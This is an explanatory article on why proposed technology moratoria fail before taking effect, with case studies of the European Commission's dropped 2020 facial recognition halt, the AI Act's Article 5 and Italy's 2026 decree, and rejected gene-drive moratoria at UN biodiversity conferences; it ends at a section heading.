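# Why proposed technology moratoria are abandoned before they take effect

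## What a moratorium is and when a proposed one can fail

A moratorium is a temporary or conditional halt on a specified activity. Governments, scientists and campaigners propose moratoria on technologies whose risks they do not yet understand, or whose use they think is wrong. Over the past half-century they have proposed them for recombinant DNA (the joining of genetic material from different species), human cloning, facial recognition, the reflection of sunlight to cool the Earth, data centres and, most recently, the most capable AI systems. Some of these moratoria took effect. Many others never did, because their sponsors withdrew them, they were voted down, or ordinary rules replaced them. This is not always a loss, since a halt can be a bad idea, and an abandoned proposal may return in a stronger form.

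The word "moratorium" comes from Roman law, where an imperial edict could give a debtor more time to pay. In *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, the legal scholars Herzog and Parson (2016) examined twelve modern moratoria, in fields from whaling to virus research, and they define a moratorium as an essentially provisional halt. When it ends, the activity may resume, resume under controls, or be permanently banned.

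### Bans, regulation and voluntary pauses

A moratorium stops an activity until a set date or until a condition is met, whereas a ban is meant to be permanent. But the information site SRM360 notes in *SRM Bans and Moratoria* that the conditions for lifting a moratorium can be so onerous or vague that nobody could ever meet them, which effectively makes it a ban. Cook-Deegan had already complained in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, that the word sometimes meant "a ban I don't want to call a ban". One of his examples was the US Congress's repeated halts on federal funding for some research on fetuses and embryos. The halts were worded as temporary because the laws that fund the National Institutes of Health come up for renewal, but he thought the intent was permanent.

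A temporary halt can also become permanent without anyone having planned it. Whaling nations paused commercial whaling in 1982 until they could assess the whale stocks, and that pause has since become a de facto ban, according to Just Security's *Why a Global "Moratorium" on Solar Radiation Management Deployment*. People whose work a proposed moratorium would stop know this history or similar ones. If they expect the pause to become permanent, they have reason to fight it as they would a ban.

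Regulation differs from a moratorium in that it lets an activity continue under conditions. Loudoun County in Virginia, the largest data centre market in the world, decided that it could not lawfully impose a blanket moratorium on data centres, and instead required each new one to apply for a special exception. Bommarito (2026), in *Moratorium Nation*, a survey of local halts on data centres and energy projects in the United States, treats this as regulation because the county changed its permanent rules without pausing anything. He also distinguishes moratoria from administrative delay, in which officials sit on applications without announcing a halt. Herzog and Parson draw that line more loosely, and count the European Union's suspension of approvals for genetically modified crops from 1999 as a moratorium, although the EU has never officially admitted that it was one.

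A voluntary pause is harder to distinguish from a moratorium, because many voluntary pauses are moratoria. Dratwa and Prainsack, in *Scientists call for a moratorium on heritable genome editing*, distinguish halts that have the force of law, such as Israel's moratorium on human reproductive cloning, from pledges that their makers can revoke. British insurers' promise not to use genetic test results is one such pledge. A parliament can vote down a proposed legal halt but not a pledge. However, a pledge lasts only as long as its signatories want it to, and it does not bind anyone who declined to sign.

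A moratorium on regulation differs from a moratorium on a technology because it restrains lawmakers and leaves the technology alone. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* recounts how the US House of Representatives approved a ten-year halt on state AI laws in May 2025 and the Senate struck it out by 99 votes to 1 that July.

### Scope, actors and termination conditions

According to Herzog and Parson, anyone who designs a moratorium has to settle three basic matters. The scope is the set of activities that must stop. The actors are those who adopt the moratorium and those it binds, who may or may not be the same people. The termination conditions are what ends it, which can be a length of time ("after 10 years"), an event in the world, a decision procedure such as a majority vote at an annual meeting, or a combination of these.

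Suppose a coastal city wants to halt parcel delivery by drone. Its council drafts a measure whose scope is commercial delivery flights over residential streets by drones heavier than two kilograms, with exemptions for medical supplies and test flights over the harbour. The council adopts the measure, which binds delivery companies but not hobbyists. It ends when the council passes noise and safety rules or after eighteen months, whichever comes first.

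Each of these choices gives opponents something to attack. A company can build a drone that weighs 1.9 kilograms to avoid the ban. It can also argue that the council has no power to close the airspace because the national aviation authority controls it. If the council had written "until residents have confidence in drones" instead of setting an eighteen-month limit, companies could fairly say that nobody would know when the condition had been met. Careful drafting gives opponents less to attack, but it also forces supporters to find out whether they agree with one another.

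Many real texts are much looser than this. Bommarito analysed 348 American moratorium texts and found that 59 per cent never define the use they restrict and 77 per cent contain no exemptions. Local governments can evidently pass a halt without settling its scope. Problems tend to arise later, when a developer asks whether the halt covers a particular project or asks a court to throw it out.

### Three purposes and their supporters

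Herzog and Parson sort moratoria into three types by purpose. One type, the risk-management moratorium, gives people time to study a danger and bring it under control. Its supporters believe that the activity could do serious and poorly understood harm, that existing controls are inadequate, and that continuing will make the problem worse, usually because the activity is growing quickly. The standard example is the halt on certain recombinant DNA experiments that researchers adopted in 1974. They lifted it a year later at the Asilomar conference in California, under strict guidelines.

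Some insiders, meaning people who carry out the activity, such as scientists, support a halt because they share the concern. Others have tactical reasons. A laboratory that stops alone may lose ground to its rivals, whereas a collective halt stops the rivals too. Insiders who see the public growing alarmed can also use a halt to show that they take the risks seriously, gain time to explain themselves to policymakers, and head off heavier restrictions written without them. *The Science and Politics of Moratoria* adds a less flattering motive, which is that a moratorium can help attract money for further research while appearing neutral about what that research will find.

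A principled-conflict moratorium comes from people who think the activity is wrong in itself. They would prefer a ban but lack the votes or authority to get one, so they accept a halt as a partial victory. Herzog and Parson found only one pure example among their twelve cases, the American halt on fetal research. A safety study cannot settle such a dispute. Cook-Deegan contrasts recombinant DNA, whose hazards experiments could test, with fetal research, where the dispute was about the moral standing of the fetus. This is why insiders may back a risk-management halt, which good evidence can end, yet refuse a principled-conflict one, since no result they could produce would satisfy the people who stopped them.

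Herzog and Parson conjecture that insiders will never support a principled-conflict moratorium, so a government or other outside authority must always impose it. This is plausible, but it may be partly true by definition. They treat researchers' involvement in proposals for a moratorium on solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet) as a sign that principled opposition there is weak. If insider support counts as evidence that a moratorium is of another type, no principled-conflict moratorium will ever have it. There is also only one pure example, which is too few to test the conjecture.

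The remaining type is the bargaining moratorium, in which parties to a negotiation agree to refrain from acts that each finds tempting but that would wreck the talks. In 1997, for example, the United States promised not to lease drilling tracts in a disputed part of the Gulf of Mexico until it had reached an agreement with Mexico. The parties to such a halt are all insiders, and they can accept it without thinking the activity wrong or unusually dangerous, because they expect to gain from the eventual deal.

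Real proposals often mix these purposes, because people with a principled objection seldom have the numbers to win alone and must recruit others who worry about risk. The alliance helps get a moratorium onto the agenda, but its members then disagree over the text. Just Security, arguing against a solar geoengineering moratorium, points out that those who want to stop the technology permanently will try to make the moratorium as hard as possible to lift, while those who want political cover for research will ask for a lighter restriction, such as a fixed term. Both groups can sign an open letter calling for a moratorium, but it is much harder to write a termination clause that both will accept.

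### Where a proposal can be lost

A proposal passes through several hands before it binds anyone, and it can stop at each of these points:

- Drafters remove it before the text reaches a vote. Outsiders may never hear of it unless an earlier draft leaks.
- A legislature or conference votes it down, or an executive refuses to sign it. Maine's legislature passed a statewide halt on large data centres, which the governor vetoed in April 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Nation's first state moratorium on data centers vetoed by Maine's governor* (2026).
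- Its sponsors withdraw it because they cannot get agreement. The danger is greatest under a consensus rule, by which a text passes only if no party formally objects, so that a single objector is enough.
- The adopting body approves it, but it never enters into force. The treaty banning all nuclear tests, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1996, needs ratification by 44 named states and still lacks some of them. It is a ban and not a moratorium, but a treaty-based moratorium could stall in the same way.
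- Lawmakers replace it before its start date, for instance with a system of permits.
- The adopting body lifts it almost at once, or a court voids it. In 1975 Virginia's Supreme Court threw out Fairfax County's emergency halt on development filings because, as Bommarito explains, state law gave the county no power to impose one.

Some moratoria fail after a body has approved them. A treaty may never enter into force, or lawmakers may replace a halt before it starts or lift it within weeks. These cases are similar to abandonment and belong in the same inquiry because the same pressures act on them. Opponents who lose the vote can still fight ratification, lobby for a milder substitute, or press for repeal.

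A moratorium belongs on this list if it gave way to pressure before achieving its purpose, and not simply because it was short. The recombinant DNA moratorium lasted about a year, but it ended because scientists had agreed on how to do the experiments safely, which was its purpose.

### Why nobody can state a failure rate

There is no reliable figure for how often proposed moratoria fail. When Herzog and Parson reviewed the scholarship in 2016, they found that most of it described a single case and that no study drew on more than two. They examined twelve cases themselves, but for practical reasons they included only moratoria that had been enacted, formally or in effect. This excluded a proposed halt on editing the human germline (DNA that passes to descendants). Their sample can show a good deal about how enacted moratoria work, but not what distinguishes them from proposals that were never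 enacted.

Later work does not appear to have closed the gap. Spivak, Cohen and Adashi (2018), in *Moratoria and Innovation in the Reproductive Sciences*, explore the history and transparency of moratoria in one field and criticise lawmakers for enacting them in haste. Bommarito has by far the largest collection, with at least 222 American communities in 30 states by April 2026, but all of them enacted their halts. *Efficacy of AI Activism* addresses a different question, estimating how much activists influenced outcomes such as Europe's halt on modified crops. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) does study abandonment, but of AI systems. Its researchers searched a public repository of AI incidents for words such as "suspension" and "scrapped", then read the cases they found. Nobody seems to keep a comparable repository of proposed moratoria. The closest thing may be SRM360's map of American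 bills against solar geoengineering, which includes those that died in committee. However, it covers one technology in one country, and the bills propose bans rather than moratoria.

Partial counts for data centres show how much a failure rate would depend on the adopting body. By mid-June 2026, legislators in at least 14 US states had tried to pass a construction moratorium that year, and none had succeeded (ION Analytics, 2026). A month later, New York's governor imposed one by executive order, according to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026). Local voters, by contrast, favoured tighter controls in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures on data centres decided by 4 November, according to a tally cited in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). Not all of those measures were moratoria, so the figures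 are not directly comparable. Still, a researcher who looked only at state legislatures in June would have recorded only failures, even though scores of towns and counties had halts in force.

The failure rate of proposed moratoria depends on what counts as a proposal and what counts as failure. Counting every editorial that calls for a halt would mean that nearly all proposals fail, while counting only motions before a town council could give a low rate. Outcomes can be just as hard to classify. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty, adopted a decision on geoengineering that many people call a moratorium. Just Security describes it as a non-binding invitation to governments to consider holding back, and SRM360 reports that no country has adopted the halt it invites.

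## Dropped at the drafting stage: facial recognition in the European Union

In January 2020 the press learned that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had been considering a halt of three to five years on facial recognition in public places. Within days the Commission had a new draft without it. The Commission had never proposed the halt, though headlines called the change a retreat. In an internal paper, its officials had described the halt, given reasons against it, and recommended other measures. Drafting is the earliest stage at which a moratorium can be dropped, and "abandoned" overstates how far this one had got. The idea later came back, and in 2024 the EU passed a law permanently banning most live facial recognition by police.

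Facial recognition software turns an image of a face into numbers, based on features such as the distance between the eyes, and compares them with numbers on file. According to the Italian newspaper article *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (Il Post, 2026), the software calculates how alike two faces are and returns a list of candidates with similarity scores, so it does not strictly recognise anyone. At an airport gate, it compares one traveller with one passport photograph. But the European dispute is about remote biometric identification, in which cameras check everyone who passes against a database, usually without their cooperation.

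Small error rates matter a great deal here. If 100,000 people walk through a station in a day and the software wrongly matches one in 10,000 of them to a police watchlist, it will flag ten innocent people that day, whether or not anyone on the list is there.

### What the leaked draft contained

The document was a draft white paper on artificial intelligence. The Commission uses white papers to consult the public on ideas before it writes any law, so even the final version would not have been legally binding. Agence Europe's *European Commission abandons idea of a moratorium on facial recognition* dates the draft to December 2019. The draft leaked in mid-January 2020.

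Stolton reported in *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI 'White Paper'*, for the news site Euractiv, that officials had listed five options for regulating AI: a voluntary label for trustworthy systems, requirements for public authorities combined with measures on facial recognition, binding requirements for high-risk applications, changes to safety and liability law, and a system of supervision by national authorities. The halt was one possibility within the second option. The Commission was weighing specific rules for facial recognition in public spaces against a temporary ban, according to *European Strategy on artificial intelligence*, an analysis by Gasparotti and Harta (2020) for the German think tank cep.

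The prohibition described in the draft would have covered public and private users for "a definite period (e.g. 3–5 years)", while experts developed a sound method for assessing the technology's effects and ways to manage its risks. Its fixed term and stated purpose make it a risk-management moratorium. Its scope was less settled, because the Commission thought exceptions should be considered for research and development and for "security purposes". Read broadly, "security purposes" would have exempted the police.

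The same officials argued against the ban. *Europe is mulling tough new limits on the use of facial recognition* (Drozdiak, 2020) quotes the leak, in which they wrote that such a ban would be far-reaching and "might hamper the development and uptake of this technology". They preferred to concentrate on fully implementing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, according to Statewatch's *EU mulls five-year ban on facial recognition tech in public areas*. They favoured the last three options on the list, which did not include the one containing the ban. The January coverage therefore already showed that the Commission was leaning against a ban.

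### From the leak to the white paper

The next draft is dated 21 January 2020, less than a week after the leak. Agence Europe read it and found no reference to a moratorium. The proposed obligations for public administrations were also gone, so the drafters had removed the whole second option. They had added a warning that the rules should not be "overly prescriptive", especially for small businesses. On mass surveillance, they asked only for "clear criteria about which individuals should be identified", as quoted from Euractiv in Biometric Update's *EU no longer considering facial recognition ban in public spaces*.

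The public learned of the deletion at the end of the month from Reuters' *European Union drops idea of facial recognition ban in public areas* (2020). On 13 February Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's vice-president for digital policy, told journalists that there would be no EU-level measure for now. She said the coming white paper used "a very lawyered up language" to say "let's pause and figure out" whether any situations justified remote facial recognition. This pause applied to EU legislation and did not require national police forces to stop using the technology. The Next Web (2020) reported that governments could make their own decisions in the meantime.

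The European Commission's white paper, published on 19 February, proposed always treating remote biometric identification as high-risk, which would subject it to requirements on matters such as training data, accuracy and human oversight. The Commission also pointed out that EU law already prohibited processing biometric data to identify people, except under specific conditions. The GDPR's main exception is for substantial public interest, and a separate directive lets police process such data where strictly necessary. The Commission promised a "broad European debate" about which circumstances, "if any", could justify public authorities or companies using the technology in public places.

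The words "if any" left a ban possible, but campaigners immediately recognised that a debate imposes no duties on police forces already using the cameras. Statewatch's *EU backtracks on plans to ban facial recognition* quotes Diego Naranjo of European Digital Rights, a network of civil-liberties groups, who wanted the EU to prevent deployment until it fully understood the effects. Liberties' *EU Commission Embraces Remote Facial Recognition?* predicted that police forces would use the technology as they saw fit, often based on questionable readings of national law.

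### Who opposed the halt, and who influenced the Commission

The best inside account is a Financial Times article that The Irish Times ran as *EU backs away from call for blanket ban on facial recognition tech*. One unnamed person with direct knowledge of the discussions said the ban was very popular among civil rights campaigners, but "the security community" opposed it "because they think it's a good tool". Another, who knew the earlier draft, said the Commission's departments had never seriously discussed the proposal.

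These two statements are hard to reconcile. If the departments never seriously discussed the halt, security officials had little to defeat. The objection itself is credible, because police forces and interior ministries used the technology and had plans for it. Germany wanted automatic facial recognition at 134 railway stations and 14 airports, according to Stolton, and France was preparing a legal framework for its use in video surveillance. London's Metropolitan Police had just approved live use. An EU halt without a security exception would have disrupted all such projects inside the Union, but the draft had contemplated that exception. The security community may have doubted that the exception would survive or disliked the precedent, or the objection may have mattered less than the quotation suggests, but no public document settles which explanation is right.

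At a conference in Brussels on 20 January, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, said that governments should tackle facial recognition sooner rather than later and that there might be "a waiting period". Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, opposed a ban, comparing it to using a meat cleaver where a scalpel would do. According to a Reuters report in The Japan Times, his reasons were that charities were using facial recognition to find missing children and that he thought a technology improves only through use. He preferred to identify specific problems, including mass surveillance, and write rules to prevent them.

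The evidence that Smith persuaded the Commission to drop the halt is poor, even though the draft without it is dated the next day. A day is very little time to do that and redraft a long policy paper, and the December version already contained the innovation argument. Pichai, who ran the larger company, had taken the other side. His position may have mattered little to Google commercially, since the company had said a month earlier that its cloud business was not offering general-purpose facial recognition while it worked out safeguards. He also supported the halt only mildly, since he asked regulators in the same speech for a "proportionate approach".

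Other claims of influence are even vaguer. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU Commission Publishes Its White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) says the deletion followed concerns from "various stakeholders", without naming them. Reuters noted that the US government had urged Europe that month to avoid aggressive regulation, but this advice was about AI in general. The documents do establish that, before anyone outside the Commission had seen the draft, officials were worried about holding back the technology. Gasparotti and Harta shared this worry and added that non-European companies already dominated the market.

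The division of powers between the Union and its member states probably mattered too, although none of the reporting shows that it decided the outcome. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and national governments run the police. The Union can legislate on data protection, including how police handle personal data, but a general halt on a policing tool would have invited a dispute over how far that power reaches. A February draft described by the Financial Times let each government decide when to permit facial recognition and recommended that independent bodies assess each proposed use. This avoided the dispute but gave the decision to the governments whose agencies wanted the technology.

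Civil-liberties groups had asked for more than the draft offered. According to EPIC's *EU Leaders to Consider Ban on Face Surveillance* (2020), more than 100 organisations petitioned data protection officials in autumn 2019 for a moratorium until legal rules, technical standards and ethical guidelines were in place. They worried about wrongful matches, but their case did not depend on the technology being inaccurate. Liberties argued that people who know the police can identify them in a crowd will be less willing to speak freely or to meet others and protest, a problem that better software makes worse. A three-year study of impacts could therefore satisfy people who worried about errors without addressing the objections of those who opposed the technology on principle.

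### Why the halt was easy to delete

Nobody is formally responsible for defending a sentence in an internal draft. Removing a clause from a bill already before a legislature takes an amendment, a vote and usually some public explanation, but here a few officials could remove the halt by leaving it out of the next version. No commissioner had endorsed it in public, so none had to explain a change of mind, and the Commission declined to comment when the Financial Times asked.

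The halt's likely supporters were outside the Commission. They learned of it through a leak, and by the time they could organise, there was already a draft without it. But the agencies that would have had to stop using facial recognition belonged to the governments whose cooperation the Commission needed for any AI law. These agencies could point to stations and airports where they wanted to use the technology, while the halt would have protected the general public, most of whom did not know it had been proposed.

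The Commission was also short of time. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had promised a new legislative approach to AI within 100 days of taking office on 1 December, or by about 10 March. A disputed idea that the departments had not discussed would have been an obvious cut. This is an inference from the dates, but it would explain why the obligations for public administrations disappeared at the same time, which lobbying against the halt alone would not.

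Michael Veale, a digital policy lecturer at University College London, gave MIT Technology Review a different explanation. He said the Commission often takes more extreme positions in early drafts as a political tactic. On that view, the halt was meant to make strict regulation look moderate by comparison. This is possible, but the December text also included arguments against the halt, which makes it a strange opening position.

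Whether the deletion did much harm depends on the exception for security. A broad exception would have let the police carry on while shops and stadiums had to stop. If there had been no exception, the halt would have interrupted police projects, but not necessarily soon, because a binding halt would have needed legislation, and the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption. A separate, shorter law might have passed faster, but campaigners who thought in February 2020 that Europe had been about to switch off its facial recognition cameras were still mistaken.

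### The idea returns in the AI Act

Demand for restrictions grew after the proposed moratorium was dropped. In its June 2020 response to the white paper consultation, the digital rights organisation Access Now (2020) asked for a ban on biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance. In January 2021 a European Parliament report proposed a moratorium in public and semi-public spaces, according to EPIC's *European Parliament Guidelines Call for Moratorium on Facial Recognition* (2021). The idea then had the support of an EU institution, but a weak sponsor, because only the Commission can formally propose most EU laws.

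Before the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a draft leaked, and 40 members of the Parliament wrote to demand a ban on facial recognition in public spaces. They cited false reports of innocent people, discrimination and a chilling effect on society, Verdict reported. The Commission proposed a narrower ban, which would prohibit police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces except to search for victims of crime, prevent serious threats or track down suspects. European watchdogs thought this too weak, according to Silicon Republic's *The issues with the EU's draft regulation on facial recognition AI* (2022).

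From this point the restriction had supporters who could vote on it. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must both approve an EU law, and each can amend it. In June 2023 the Parliament voted for a full ban on real-time use and, in the same plenary session, rejected an attempt to restore exceptions. A handful of officials had settled the matter in private in 2020, but weakening the ban now required a majority in an open vote.

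But the Parliament needed the Council's agreement, and police use became one of the largest stumbling blocks in their negotiations. The Council wanted several exceptions for law enforcement, as Biometric Update's *Countdown for businesses to comply with leaked EU AI Act draft begins* reported. The deal they reached in December 2023 restored the exceptions in a narrower form than the Commission had proposed. The Commission's 2021 text would have allowed police to search for suspects in any of the 32 kinds of offence on the European Arrest Warrant list, provided the offence carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. The final Act lists 16 kinds of offence and raises the threshold to four years.

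| | Draft halt, December 2019 | Commission proposal, April 2021 | Parliament's position, June 2023 | AI Act as adopted, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must stop | Public and private users | Police and other law enforcement | All users | Police and other law enforcement |
| Activity | Facial recognition in public spaces | Real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces | As in the 2021 proposal | As in the 2021 proposal |
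| Duration | Three to five years | No end date | No end date | No end date |
| Exceptions | Possibly research and security | Three | None | Three, with a shorter list of crimes |

The Act's prohibition is stricter than the 2019 draft halt because it has no expiry date and applies to the police, whom the draft might have exempted. But it is looser on shops, since it does not cover a supermarket that scans its customers' faces. Data protection law and the Act's separate requirements for high-risk systems govern that use.

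### Exceptions and safeguards in Article 5

Article 5 of the Act lists prohibited practices. It allows real-time remote biometric identification by law enforcement only where strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- a targeted search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- the prevention of a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or of a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
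- the location or identification of a person suspected of a listed serious crime, among them terrorism, murder, rape, drug trafficking and armed robbery.

Even then, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically targeting, within limits of time, place and the people covered. They must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, though in an emergency they may register it later. Each use needs prior authorisation from a judicial authority or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. In a justified emergency, police may start first, but they must request authorisation within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. They may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on someone solely because the system produced a match. They must also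 notify the national market surveillance and data protection authorities of each use.

The exceptions apply only in member states that pass a national law allowing them; elsewhere, the prohibition is complete. The law may allow all of the exceptions or only some, and may be stricter than the Act. The Act thus leaves much of the decision to national governments, as the Commission had planned to do in February 2020, but it starts from a ban and limits how far they can relax it.

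The ban covers only "real-time" use, which leaves out a good deal of police work. The definition includes short delays, so that police cannot avoid the rule by waiting a minute before running a search. The Act does not ban later searches of recorded footage, but treats them as high-risk and requires authorisation. Such searches can still be unlawful under older privacy law. In Austria, police compared a photograph from a protest with a database of more than 600,000 faces and opened a criminal investigation against an innocent person. *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*, by epicenter.works, the digital rights group that brought the complaint, reports that the authority ruled the police's actions unlawful. The decision lends some support to the officials who wrote in 2019 that existing law could deal with much of the problem, although it came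 only after the harm was done.

### Italy and the rule in practice

Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025. In July 2026 the Commission and Italy argued publicly over it, as the Italian government was preparing a decree on police use of facial recognition. According to La Provincia Unica Tv's *Ue* (2026), a Commission spokesperson said on 30 July that facial recognition in publicly accessible spaces was prohibited, and that the prohibition already applied and would become enforceable during 2026. Government sources replied that Italy would continue to respect EU law, and a parliamentary committee postponed its vote on the draft decree, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue* (2026).

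The spokesperson's statement simplified the law, which allows authorities to use the technology in three circumstances. *Stop UE a Italia su riconoscimento facciale* (Magenta, 2026) set these out a day later. Italy was entitled to legislate for these circumstances, but the question was whether its decree stayed within them.

Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026) reported that the Italian cabinet approved the decree on 4 August, with changes made after the warning from Brussels and amid tension between the governing parties. According to Il Post, the decree allows real-time identification only to prevent a specific and serious threat or to search for missing people or victims of certain crimes. Police must build a database for each operation and delete it when the authorisation expires. They may not use images gathered in bulk from the internet.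 A separate article of the decree lets them add facial recognition to existing cameras, but they can switch it on only after a crime and only to identify people already under suspicion. The changes also restricted the use of data collected in public places, and il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) lists deletion of images after seven days among the new guarantees.

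Authorisation is the weakest point. A police chief applies to a public prosecutor, who decides how, when and for how long officers may use the system. In urgent cases police can start once they have told the prosecutor, even orally. They then have 24 hours to apply, and the prosecutor has another 24 hours to decide, so the system could run for up to two days without authorisation. Il Post notes that in other parts of Italian criminal procedure a judge grants such permissions, because the prosecutor represents one side of the case. The deputy justice minister, Francesco Paolo Sisto, said that prosecutors and judges would share the oversight but did not explain exactly how.

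McConvey (2026) reported in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* that Italy had begun using real-time facial recognition by 1 October 2026, while the EU's fundamental rights agency monitored concerns about privacy and surveillance. The Commission's intervention was followed by tighter drafting but did not stop deployment. Each year, the Act requires Italian authorities to report on their use of the technology and the Commission to publish a report based on combined figures from the member states. Those figures should show how often police invoke the exceptions, which nobody could know when the Parliament and the governments argued over them in 2023.

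## Consensus rules and narrow votes: gene drives

Officials dropped the proposed European halt on facial recognition before a vote, but campaigners for a moratorium on gene drives took their proposal to international conferences, where it failed three times. In 2016 and 2018, the parties to the UN's Convention on Biological Diversity, who decide by consensus, adopted milder texts instead. In October 2025, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and conservation groups, put a moratorium to a majority vote and rejected it, reportedly by a single vote.

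A gene drive is a genetic change engineered so that more than the usual half of an animal's offspring inherit it. In the most common design, the drive cuts the matching chromosome, and the cell repairs the break by copying the drive into it. An animal that inherited one copy can then pass the change to nearly all its young, and the change can spread through a whole wild population over some generations. Scientific American's *Gene Drive Moratorium Shot Down at UN Meeting* describes a drive that makes female *Anopheles gambiae* mosquitoes infertile. Its developers, the Target Malaria project, hope to make the mosquitoes too rare to transmit malaria. Other groups want to clear islands of invasive rodents. The ability to spread makes gene drives useful, but people also fear it, because a drive can cross into a country that never agreed to it and there is no proven way to recall it.

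### Cancún, 2016

When the convention's parties met in 2014, gene drives were largely theoretical. By their next meeting, in Cancún, Mexico, in December 2016, researchers had tested them in yeast, fruit flies and mosquitoes. A joint call for a global moratorium had the support of 168 organisations, according to Friends of the Earth International's *Greater regulation needed on synthetic biology at the COP 13* (2016). The campaigners wanted to stop laboratory work as well as field trials until there were safeguards and international rules.

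Inter Press Service reported that African and Caribbean countries, El Salvador, Bolivia and Venezuela favoured a moratorium, while Australia, Brazil and Canada led the opposition. It also reported that the declaration then under negotiation did not contain the word "moratorium". The *Daily report for 15 December 2016* (2016) by IISD, a research institute that covers environmental negotiations, describes the milder draft passage that delegates were debating. The passage called for governments to apply a precautionary approach to gene-drive releases until there were thorough risk assessments. Australia, New Zealand and Canada wanted to delete it. Brazil proposed limiting precaution to "threats of significant reduction or loss of biodiversity" and making it subject to domestic law, which Egypt and India opposed.

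The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity avoided choosing by adopting a decision that reaffirmed their earlier call for a precautionary approach and noted that a paragraph from 2014 "can also apply to some living modified organisms containing gene drives". *Decision COP XII/24* shows that the earlier call, made in 2012, already contained Brazil's two limits almost word for word. The new decision therefore gave governments that wanted precaution a mention of gene drives while including Brazil's formula by reference.

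The press called this a rejection, but ETC Group, which had wanted the moratorium, called it progress in *UN Biodiversity Convention grapples with threats posed by extreme biotech industry* (2016). Kevin Esvelt, a gene-drive researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had opposed the moratorium but wanted more openness, for instance through a mandatory register of gene-drive work. He did not get the register, and told Scientific American that the outcome was "a victory for the status quo".

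### Sharm El-Sheikh, 2018

Two years later the parties came much closer to the wording of a moratorium. IISD's *Summary report, 13–28 November 2018* (2018) records a paragraph with two options in square brackets, which in UN drafts mark words that delegates have not agreed. Governments would apply a precautionary approach either "with regard to" or "and refrain from" the release of gene-drive organisms. The second option would have been a halt with no end date. The European Union proposed a compromise, under which governments would refrain from releases unless they had assessed the risks and put relevant measures in place.

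In the decision they adopted, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity called on governments to "only consider introducing organisms containing engineered gene drives into the environment" when three conditions hold:

- there are scientifically sound risk assessments for the particular case;
- measures are in place to avoid or minimise harm, "as appropriate";
- "where appropriate", those responsible have sought or obtained the consent of Indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected, in line with national circumstances and legislation.

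The conditions also cover experimental releases. "Only consider when" sets much the same test as "refrain unless", so the decision kept the substance of the EU's compromise without the word "refrain". But each government decides for itself what is appropriate and whether it has met the conditions. It can go ahead with a release once it completes its own assessment, whereas a moratorium would have made every release wait until the halt ended.

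Both sides claimed victory, according to an extract from *Nature*'s report published by the Genetic Literacy Project. In Grens's *No Ban on Gene Drives*, Jim Thomas of ETC Group says, "It's not a formal moratorium, but it gets pretty close." But Guy Kastler of the peasants' movement La Via Campesina said the UN should have decided on a clear moratorium, in a press release quoted by Intellectual Property Watch (2018). GMWatch (2018), a site critical of genetic modification, expected the decision to slow releases in practice, because experts would need years to write guidance on assessing the risks. The parties to the convention's biosafety protocol did not welcome guidance for gene drives until 2024, and the Convention on Biological Diversity describes that guidance as voluntary.

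### The arithmetic of consensus

The convention has 196 parties. If each independently accepts a text with probability 0.99, the chance that all of them accept is 0.99 to the power 196, or about 14 per cent. For an even chance of adoption, each party would have to be about 99.6 per cent likely to accept. Under majority voting, a text would pass about nine times in ten if each party supported it with a probability of only 0.55.

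At real conferences, texts pass much more often than 14 per cent of the time. In 2018 the parties adopted 37 decisions under the convention. If each party had decided independently, about five of 37 such texts would have passed. One reason for the difference is that governments negotiate in groups. If the 196 parties acted as ten blocs, each 99 per cent likely to accept, a text would pass about 90 per cent of the time. Governments also trade concessions across topics, and few want to be the only objector late on the last night. A government that dislikes a text can let it pass and record its reservations, as South Korea and Switzerland did in 2018 over guidelines on traditional knowledge.

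The opponents of a gene-drive moratorium were known in advance, and their chance of accepting one was close to zero. One such party is enough to bring the probability of consensus close to zero, however keen the other 195 are. The calculation also leaves out this obstacle, because it assumes that objections arise by chance among the 196 governments.

Negotiators get round this by changing the text until nobody objects. Vague wording helps because governments that disagree can each interpret it in their own way. A government that fears gene drives can read "only consider" as a prohibition with narrow exceptions, and one that wants them can read it as permission subject to an assessment. The convention's 2010 decision on geoengineering can also be read in conflicting ways. The disagreement continues after the text is adopted. Todd Kuiken, who sat on the convention's expert panel, told *Nature*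 that the countries licensing a release would have to interpret the 2018 text, and he saw no quick end to the debate.

A consensus rule also makes a moratorium hard to lift. If the parties had adopted a moratorium with no end date, a single government could have stopped them from lifting it. Researchers who might have accepted a three-year moratorium therefore had good reason to oppose an open-ended one, whatever its sponsors intended.

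Drafting still works this way. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026), a draft decision from August, leaves open whether to "remind" or "urge" governments to take a precautionary approach, and puts the whole paragraph in brackets. It also offers a choice between setting up a new expert group and declaring one unnecessary. Third World Network, which follows the talks for campaigners, called the draft "heavily bracketed". The parties nevertheless adopted a decision on synthetic biology in Yerevan that October, according to the convention's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

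### Motion 133

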